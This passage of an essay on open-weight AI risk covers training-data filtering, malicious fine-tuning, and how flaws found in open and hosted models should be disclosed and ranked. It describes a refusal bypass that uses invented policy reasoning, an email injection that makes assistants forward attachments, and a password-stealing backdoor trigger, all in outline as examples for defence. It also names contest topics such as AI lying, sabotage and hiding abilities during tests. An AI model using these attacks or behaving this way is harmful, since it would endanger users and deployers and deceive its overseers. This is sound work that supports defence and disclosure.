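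Their filter first checked each document for a list of keywords, which took little computing. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these words to need further checking. A small language model that the researchers had trained on labelled examples then judged whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subject. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the main model. A stricter version skipped the second check and dropped every document that the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training set.

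The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards the researchers added after training withstood. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects didn't fall.

The experiment was limited because the attackers trained on only 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the amount of text used in the original training. The attacker OpenAI imagined, with a million dollars or more to spend, could train on far more. The models were also small, and the researchers trained even the unfiltered one only until it got half the questions right on a test of biothreat-related knowledge, where guessing would get a quarter. A large modern model might infer some of the missing facts from other things it learned in training.

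Filtering also failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because the models could still use it. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what its developer had removed. Circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal activity on harmful material, gave some protection in this case. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

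OpenAI's results were even less encouraging. It had cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but not for its hosted model o4-mini. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both models and expected o4-mini to be better at biology, but the two had similar scores on both biology and general tests.

These findings are compatible. If 100 documents describe a technique, halving them leaves 50, which may be enough for a large model to learn it. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all such documents. Their comparison is also cleaner, because their models differed only in the filtering, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini may have differed in other ways that affected their biology scores. OpenAI's result is therefore good evidence against halving the data but weak evidence against thorough filtering.

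Thinking Machines thinks filtering might work best where an ability depends on particular facts. Much of biology rests on specific experimental results, such as which conditions and reagents work, and a model learns these from particular documents. Filtering is less promising for hacking, which draws on the same programming skill that makes a model useful to software developers. OpenAI's tests fit this, since general faults such as poor planning held gpt-oss back. A developer who removed every document on hacking might still produce a model good at hacking by making it better at writing and running code.

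For now, filtering the training data looks like the safeguard that is hardest to remove after release. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also describes it that way. It is still unclear how well filtering would protect a leading model. To find out, a developer would need to train filtered and unfiltered versions of a model with at least 100 billion weights, then give both to attackers with a million-dollar budget and a web browser. If the attackers could make the filtered version as capable as the unfiltered one for a few thousand dollars, filtering would only delay them slightly. The developer should also test the filtered version's knowledge of ordinary biology, since a strict keyword filter may remove material that doctors and students need.

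### How far open models trail hosted ones

The risk from latent capabilities depends heavily on how quickly open models acquire the abilities of the best hosted ones. In April 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. The table shows part of the reason for the difference between these estimates.

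| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

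DeepSeek did nearly as well as the American models on the first two tests, which are widely used, and much worse on the other three, which its own report left out. CAISI's PortBench and the puzzles aren't public, so developers have less chance to prepare for them. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it is harder to accuse it of picking those that favoured American models. It estimated the hacking score from a subset of attempts, so that figure is less certain.

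CAISI also combined its tests into one scale, on which each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

An eight-month lag gives defenders a short but useful period to see what a hosted model does, fix software and improve screening before anyone can download a similar model. But the lag probably differs between abilities, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues give a range of 3 to 12 months.

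OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a hosted system launched in July 2025, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. If open models were eight months behind in those subjects too, the best of them would have reached the same level around March 2026. This is only a guess, because CAISI's tests included science but not biological weapons. Even so, a developer releasing a strong open model now would be unwise to assume that OpenAI's reassuring result for gpt-oss still applies.

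### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow, while absolute risk is the harm people could do with the model, whatever else is available. OpenAI relied heavily on marginal risk when it released gpt-oss, as did Thinking Machines with Inkling, both arguing that people could already download models with similar abilities.

The argument is reasonable for a single release. If a model that can help with a dangerous task is already on thousands of computers, withholding a second model of equal ability takes nothing away from an attacker, but it deprives researchers and small companies of a useful model. Open models also help defenders, who can adapt them to look for flaws in their own systems.

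This reasoning becomes a problem when many developers apply it one after another. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the best earlier one on a test of dangerous knowledge, and testers treat differences of under five points as noise. Every release passes, but after ten of them the score has risen by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of releases doesn't gradually push open models to the High or Critical level.

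Two models with equal scores may not be equally dangerous. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or how easily it can be customised, might make harmful abilities easier to use. It said that finding a model doesn't advance the most dangerous abilities is "important but not sufficient".

Tse and colleagues propose a fixed limit in addition to the comparison. A developer would suspend the release of a model that crossed a "red line" in an area such as biological threats or cyberattacks, even if other models were nearly as capable. They want lower warning levels for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody can monitor downloaded copies. They would also let the limit depend on how well society can protect itself, for example by screening DNA orders.

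A fixed limit only works if most developers hold to it, because once one has crossed it, the others lose much of their reason to stay below it. A limit that isn't public, like OpenAI's threshold for High, is also hard to enforce.

Developers can't use marginal risk to justify small increases in risk unless they also measure the total increase. An easy way to do this is to compare every new open model with a fixed baseline, such as the best open models of August 2025, as well as with its current competitors. The new and old models would all need the same malicious fine-tuning, since comparing a fine-tuned model with unaltered ones exaggerates the difference. If the total increase over two years were small, marginal risk would be a safe guide. If it were large, a series of individually acceptable increases would have added up to one that nobody had approved.

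Test scores alone wouldn't show that the extra ability helped anyone do harm. To test that, researchers could ask novices to carry out a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. One group would use a search engine, and the others would use successive generations of open models with their refusals removed. If each generation made the novices more successful, there would be a strong case for a fixed limit, even if each improvement was small.

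### A flaw to report or a property to measure

Tse and colleagues, OpenAI and Thinking Machines all treat dangerous abilities as something developers should measure before release, with good reason. These abilities come from the model's size, training data and general skill, not from a mistake that a patch could correct. After release, the developer can't recall the copies in response to a report, and a report that explains how to bring the abilities out might help attackers more than defenders. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers of powerful open models should have to provide safety assurances early, because waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

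But a developer's measurements can miss things. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that gpt-oss may have unintended effects in areas they didn't measure, and OpenAI also ran a public red-teaming contest in which outsiders looked for flaws in the model. If an outsider found that a cheap round of fine-tuning made an open model much better at planning an attack than its developer had reported, the finding would be worth reporting to the developer. The developer could hold back its next model, and defenders could prepare for what the current one can do.

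The two views differ mostly over timing, and both can apply to the same dangerous ability. It is harder to know how often outsiders find abilities that a careful developer missed. To measure this, independent teams could take a released model's weights and a fixed budget and try to beat the developer's published worst-case scores. If they seldom did so by more than a few points, testing before release would be enough, and later reports of latent capabilities would mostly repeat what was already known. If they often beat the scores by a wide margin, developers would need a way to receive such reports and would have reason to leave a larger margin of safety in their next estimate.

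These teams would need the same tests and scoring method, which few developers publish in full. OpenAI described its biology tests in some detail, so outsiders could at least try to build on its work. Thinking Machines gave no scores for Inkling, so an outside team that got a worrying result from it couldn't tell whether the company had already seen the same thing.

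## How reports should be ranked for open and hosted models

Anyone who finds a flaw in a language model has to decide whom to tell, when to publish and how much to reveal. In software security, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately so that those affected can act before attackers learn of it. The finder and the developer often agree to keep the flaw private for a period, called an embargo. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such disclosures between finders and software makers since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026).

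### What an embargo buys

Suppose a researcher finds an attack on a hosted assistant, and the host needs 30 days to build a filter against it. If she publishes at once, attackers have 30 days to use the attack. If she waits until the filter is running, it protects every customer before attackers learn of the attack, unless someone else finds it sooner.

Suppose the attack works on an open model that 1,000 firms have built into products. The developer may be able to train a corrected version in 30 days, but the firms can't install it until they hear about it, and the developer has no list of them. Even if it did, it couldn't expect 1,000 firms to keep the flaw secret. When the flaw is published, nearly all of them would still be running the flawed model.

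The delay is still useful if someone acts during it. The developer can prepare a warning that tells deployers what to change, such as an assistant's permission to send files. A hosting site can withdraw the download, which helps most when few people have copied the model. Companies that run the model for customers can add filters. The developer can also use the report to train and test its next model.

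Each of these steps depends on the report reaching the right people. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, Infosecurity Magazine (2025) named 14 services and programs through which developers could use it, including Azure, AWS, Ollama and Hugging Face. A report sent only to OpenAI doesn't reach any of them unless OpenAI passes it on. The length of an embargo should therefore depend on how much these other parties can do before it ends, and a very serious flaw may deserve a short embargo if nobody can do anything about it in private.

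### What companies accept now

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found no reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. The table shows how often the policies explicitly accept or exclude five kinds of report.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
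|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Stealing the model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Poisoned training data | 6 | 1 |
| Leaked data | 4 | 2 |
| Refusal bypasses | 3 | 8 |

The counts are small, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report of an AI flaw. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although its policy doesn't mention AI flaws.

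These policies suit hosted models better than open ones. Of the ten that mention model theft, nine accept reports of it, but theft is not a concern for a model that anyone can download.

Companies give two main reasons for excluding refusal bypasses from bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be impossible. OpenAI says that problems in a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty because nobody can fix them directly. Google's point about the user's session is a better reason to exclude bypasses in open models than in its own hosted ones, because bypassing a hosted model's refusals may be the only way to get dangerous help from the strongest system available, and the people this hurts are outside the session.

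In 2023, Google and Microsoft became the first companies to say they would accept reports of model theft. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google now defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its AI bounty. Google sends reports of harmful content to other channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those channels and found a thumbs-down button and a legal form, neither with room to explain how a jailbreak works.

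Meta asks for reports of privacy and security problems in its language models, such as the extraction of training data, and pays at least $500 for any report it rewards. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it excludes jailbreaks. Accepting reports of data extraction but not jailbreaks makes sense because Meta has published the weights of many of its models, but the rules don't explain what Meta would do about personal data in a model that people have already downloaded.

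Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty programme for generative AI, takes reports about any company's system, so a researcher can use it to report a flaw in an open model whose developer has no reporting channel. Mozilla can't fix another company's model, but Longpre and colleagues list 0DIN among the programmes that share reports with other organisations.

### OpenAI's contest for gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, the day it published gpt-oss, OpenAI opened a contest on the data science competition site Kaggle, with ten prizes of $50,000. It asked entrants to find up to five previously unreported problems in the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b (*Red‑Teaming Challenge*, Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025). Under the rules, entrants could inspect the weights but couldn't retrain or alter them, so the contest tested how the model behaves as released.

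The rules listed nine topics, including lying to achieve a goal, sabotaging work, misusing tools, leaking training data or secrets, and hiding abilities during tests. Most of these could hurt a user who asked for nothing harmful, so they matter in an open model whether or not jailbreaks do. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations scored each finding from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method, but not on whether anyone could act on it.

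More than 5,900 people in over 600 teams took part in OpenAI's red-teaming challenge, according to MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025). OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a full account of the results, so most of the evidence comes from entrants. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes a closing workshop at which 15 teams presented. One team got past the model's rules by adding invented reasoning about a made-up policy to the prompt, and the same trick worked on o4-mini, one of OpenAI's hosted models. A team that ranked in the top 20 studied weaknesses in safeguards that depend on a model reasoning about its rules. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, concluded that companies need to oversee the whole agent and not just the model inside it, though it sells a product for doing this.

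Refusal bypasses did well in a contest that hadn't listed them as a topic. The o4-mini result is a good reason to keep collecting them, because a bypass found in an open model may expose a weakness that the developer can still fix in a hosted one. But developers should reproduce these findings before acting on them. Durner, for example, later corrected a chart in his entry because a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of an effect.

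Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, pointed out that by publishing the weights OpenAI had given up the power to enforce safeguards or withdraw access. She also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings. Her criticism would have had less force if OpenAI had let entrants attack a hosted copy for three weeks, fixed what it could, and then published the weights. Under this plan entrants could not have inspected the weights, as at least one team did for its analysis, but OpenAI could have given a few vetted teams supervised access to them.

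OpenAI treated its hosted flagship differently. A month later, its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. A host can use such a finding because it can block the prompt for every customer.

### The competing proposals

Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety organisation MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, think the current system discourages people from reporting jailbreaks. Among leading developers, they found only OpenAI and Anthropic had concrete ways to report them. For jailbreaks related to weapons, both companies require researchers to sign non-disclosure agreements that can keep a finding secret even after the company has fixed the problem. But Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model requires no such agreement and lets researchers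 tell other affected companies.

Under one proposal, developers would publish the criteria they use to judge severity, accept reports all year, and limit their secrecy terms. Later, an independent clearinghouse would grade each report, notify every affected developer at once, and set a limited embargo.

The proposal assumes that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows about it. Google disagrees, saying that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They may well be right about hosted models, but one of them also used simple published techniques to find tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful subjects in two of four leading models. A developer who blocks that many one by one will fall behind.

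The premise mostly fails for open weights. A developer can fix its own hosted copy, and a deployer who hears about the jailbreak can add the same defence, but a weight holder who wants dangerous answers can leave it out. The clearinghouse is still a good idea for open models, perhaps more so than for hosted ones, because so many parties run the same weights. But it would have to notify hosting sites, cloud services and makers of agent software as well as AI developers.

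Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have also supported programmes for reporting bypasses. Professional Security says they draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warn that sorting the reports could take a lot of work.

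They also leave open how to judge severity when nobody knows where the model is running. This is normal for an open model, because its developer can't tell whether a given copy is writing poems or managing a hospital's appointments. A conditional rating would help. For example, a report could rate a bypass as minor in a chatbot that can only produce text and serious in an agent that can change records, and each deployer could work out which rating applies.

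In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose replacing the narrow idea of a security vulnerability with that of a flaw, meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The developer would state the purpose and limits in the model card, and an independent panel would hear appeals from people whose reports the developer rejected.

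This scheme has a weakness with open models, because a developer who releases a base model "with no protections" has promised almost nothing, so few reports could count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues give Mistral as an example of a company whose sparse model card reflects its plan for others to build on the model. They suggest a "common use" clause, under which flaws in a particular use would become reportable once enough people used the model that way, whatever the card said. If thousands of firms ran a base model as an agent, for example, its developer would have to accept reports of prompt injection. Counting those firms would be difficult, since downloaded copies don't send usage data to anyone.

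Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a working tool for reporting AI flaws, after surveying 12 reporting systems and consulting 49 experts. They found that people who discovered a flaw affecting several developers had to fill in a different form for each. FLARE-AI uses one form for every kind of flaw, with six required fields and up to 30 in all. Reporters first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. They can then send the report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases.

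This suits open models well, because hosting sites and coordinators can get the report at the same time as the developer. But Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the flaws that spread through fine-tuned copies, which are where open models differ most from hosted ones. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, also calls for guidance for reporters to cover fine-tuned copies outside the developer's control. The form could help by also asking whether someone with the weights could get the same result by altering the model.

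None of these proposals ranks the five classes of flaw separately for open and hosted models. The ranking below is original reasoning that no organisation has adopted. It compares five invented reports on four questions: whether the report gives someone who holds the weights anything new, whom the flaw harms, who can act on the report, and whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders.

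### A prompt that gets past refusals

A researcher reports that a short role-playing prompt gets an open model to answer almost any question about explosives. An attacker who holds the weights gains very little from this prompt. Releasing a corrected model would not make his potential victims safer, because altered copies can appear within days of release, or within two weeks for a model as large as GLM-5.3. Deployers can add filters, and the developer can train its next model to resist the prompt.

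Publishing the prompt would help some casual misusers, but it would also let deployers test their products. This report ranks last for an open model, and the embargo can end when a working altered copy of the model appears, or after two weeks if none does. Before publishing, the researcher should try the prompt on leading hosted models. If it works on one, she also has a hosted-model report and should give the host time to respond.

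For a hosted model, the same report ranks third. The customer can't switch to an altered copy, at least for tasks that only the strongest models can do, and the host can act for everyone at once.

The best objection to ranking bypass reports last for open models is that nobody knows how many people would type a published prompt but never look for an altered model. If many would, two weeks is too short. A customer might also use a bypass to make a firm's chatbot delete records. A report of that kind has more in common with prompt injection and should rank beside it. Narayanan and Kapoor could object to third place for hosted models on the grounds that open models will soon do whatever the bypass unlocks. That is true of most tasks, but a delay of several months is worth having when the task is making a weapon.

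### An email that hijacks an assistant

Another report describes a hidden sentence that makes email assistants built on an open model forward attachments to a stranger in a third of attempts. As with the law firm's contracts, the attacker can't get these attachments by altering his own copy of the model, and the attack harms users and deployers. Deployers can respond the same day, without a new model, by requiring confirmation before an assistant sends a file. Makers of popular agent software can protect many firms at once by changing a default setting.

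Publishing the exact sentence would help attackers more than defenders at first, but deployers need a warning. So the report should go to the developer and the main makers of agent software, with an embargo of about 30 days. The researcher would then publish which assistants are at risk and how to protect them, but share the sentence itself only with people who test defences.

The same report about a hosted model also ranks second. The host can build a filter, and 90 days is a reasonable deadline. But publishing the attack may be unsafe even after the host has blocked it. As the Gray Swan contest showed, an attack that beats a robust hosted model often works on weaker ones too, including open models that no one can update centrally. The researcher should therefore test the attack on the leading open models and withhold the exact text if it works on them.

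Injection attacks should rank second only if they are unusually reliable, use a new route or defeat a defence that deployers depend on. An ordinary injection that works one time in twenty should get low priority, because one more hardly matters when a persistent attacker can already find his own.

### A trigger that steals passwords

In the next report, an open coding model uploads its user's passwords whenever a certain company's name appears in a file. The attacker gains access to other people's machines, which he could not get by changing his own copy of the model. The backdoor harms deployers and users who don't know it exists. A hosting site can withdraw the model, and deployers can stop using it or block the password uploads.

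A report of a backdoor ranks first for both open and hosted models. A backdoor can work almost every time, whereas most prompt injection attempts fail. The remedy is also simple, since users can stop using the backdoored model.

A report of a backdoor shouldn't automatically go to the developer first, because the developer or one of its employees may have planted it. It is safer to report first to a coordinator such as CERT/CC and to the hosting site. Once a second team has reproduced the behaviour, the coordinator and the site should publish the model's name and the hash of the affected file within days. Defenders will then know what to remove, and criminals will learn little they can use.

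Anyone who learns the trigger could use it against firms that haven't heard the warning, but firms need it to search their records for past attacks. The coordinator could give it to hosting sites and security teams immediately and publish it after about 30 days. With a hosted model, the host can switch to an earlier version within hours, so a few days' embargo should be enough. The host should then give customers the trigger and the dates the faulty model was running, so they can check what it did.

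One objection is that naming a model within days could ruin an honest developer if the alarm was false. Scanners may wrongly flag many clean models, so a suspicion score should never be enough to name one. The report must also include a trigger that works when someone else types it. A harder objection is that withdrawing the download warns the attacker, who may immediately use the backdoor on everyone still running the model. Some firms would probably be harmed, but waiting would leave every firm exposed to an attacker who could strike at any time.

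### A woman's private phone number

A tester finds that an open model gives a woman's correct phone number when prompted with her name, although she has deleted it from the web. Someone holding the weights could have extracted the number without the tester's report, but might not have known that the model was worth searching. The leak harms the woman and perhaps many others whose details the model has memorised. Companies that run the model can block the number, the hosting site can withdraw the download, and the developer can remove such details from the next model's training data.

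None of them can delete the number from copies that people already hold, but the woman can change it, so she should be among the first to know. Victims don't usually have a better remedy than the developer, and she wouldn't have one if the model had memorised her home address or medical history.

The number should never be published. The developer could have 90 days to find out how many people are affected, after which the tester would publish the proportion of recoverable details and a general account of the method. Cattell and colleagues describe a precedent, in which researchers privately told OpenAI about the "divergence attack" on ChatGPT and waited 90 days before publishing. The report ranks fourth for both open and hosted models, though a host can block the number within hours. A report that a model can recite a famous novel ranks lower still.

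The woman could reasonably object to fourth place, because a stalker with her number could harm her immediately, while the dangers ranked higher may never materialise. The ranking assumes that a typical report affects few people. A report showing that thousands of private addresses can be recovered from an open model should rank above most reports of latent capabilities. Reporting a leak from an open model is useful even though the data is already out, because the developer will probably use much of the same text to train its next model, and the report may prevent a second leak.

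### A cheap way to make a model dangerous

In the last report, a university team spends $3,000 fine-tuning an open model. The model's score on a test of diagnosing faults in biology experiments rises well above the developer's published worst-case estimate. A well-funded attacker with the weights could have done this without the report, but would learn from it that the attempt is worth making. The public bears the risk. The developer can delay its next model, and governments can tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

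The team should send the full report to the developer and a government testing body, such as CAISI, at the same time. If only the developer received it, the developer might be tempted to play it down. The team should keep the training recipe private indefinitely, because publishing it would help attackers far more than defenders. It can publish the score after about 30 days, because officials and other developers need to know that the earlier estimate was wrong.

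Latent capabilities rank third for an open model, provided that the model, once altered to bring them out, can do more than other open models already could. A report would rank last if it found the altered model only about level with existing open ones, as OpenAI did on most of its biology tests of gpt-oss. For a hosted model, latent capabilities rank fifth, since the host can screen fine-tuning jobs and watch how customers use the resulting models. They would become much more urgent if someone stole the weights.

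Some people don't consider a latent capability a flaw and would object to ranking it at all. A reporting channel could also fill up with such reports, since every strong model has some latent capabilities. Accepting only reports that exceed the developer's published worst case would keep the number down, but it would reward developers who publish no estimate, so reports on their models should be compared with the best open models available at the time. Another objection is that other scientists can't check a result without the recipe. The government testers can check it, and for this kind of finding that is probably the best available compromise.

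### The ranking in one table

| Flaw | Model | Rank | First recipient | Embargo | Detail to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Hosted | 1 | Host, or a coordinator if the host is a suspect | A few days | Trigger and affected dates |
| Backdoor | Open | 1 | Coordinator and hosting site | Days for the model's name, 30 days for the trigger | Name and hash, then the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Hosted | 2 | Host | Until fixed, at most 90 days | Everything, unless the attack works on other models |
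| Prompt injection | Open | 2 | Developer and makers of agent software | 30 days | Conditions and defences, but not the exact text |
| Refusal bypass | Hosted | 3 | Host | Until fixed, at most 90 days | Method in outline, without harmful answers |
| Refusal bypass | Open | 5 | Developer | Until altered copies appear, at most two weeks | Method, without harmful answers |
| Memorised personal data | Hosted | 4 | Host and the person affected | Until blocked, at most 90 days | How much is recoverable, but never the data |
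| Memorised personal data | Open | 4 | Developer and the person affected | 90 days | How much is recoverable, but never the data |
| Latent capability | Hosted | 5 | Host | Until the host has checked its screening, at most 90 days | Scores, but not the recipe |
| Latent capability | Open | 3 | Developer and a government testing body | 30 days for the scores, indefinite for the recipe | Scores and tests, but not the recipe |

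The ranks apply to typical reports. A very serious report in a lower-ranked class can be more urgent than a trivial one in a higher-ranked class. For example, a prompt that gets a leading hosted model to explain how to make a nerve agent is more urgent than an injection that makes a shopping assistant recommend the wrong kettle.

Many open models also run as a hosted service, so one report may need two rows of the table. A bypass in GLM-5.3 would rank third for Z.ai's own service and last for the downloaded copies. Z.ai should fix the service promptly, but the researcher needn't delay publication for deployers who may never install a new version. If publishing before the service is fixed would endanger it, the longer embargo should apply to both the service and the downloaded copies.

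When a product runs on another company's model, the person reporting a flaw may not know which company to tell. Piao and colleagues recommend that makers of AI products either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the models they use. Naming the exact version would be especially useful for open models, because the developer often can't alert the product's users. Users who knew the version could tell whether a public warning applied to them.

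The embargo periods are the least certain part of the ranking. Apart from the 90 days borrowed from software, they are guesses about how quickly hosting sites, deployers and makers of agent software would respond. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could improve them by recording, for each report, how many of the parties it notified acted before publication and when attackers first used the flaw. If hardly any deployers acted during the 30 days allowed for prompt injection, that period should be shorter, because the embargo would be delaying the warning to people who needed it.
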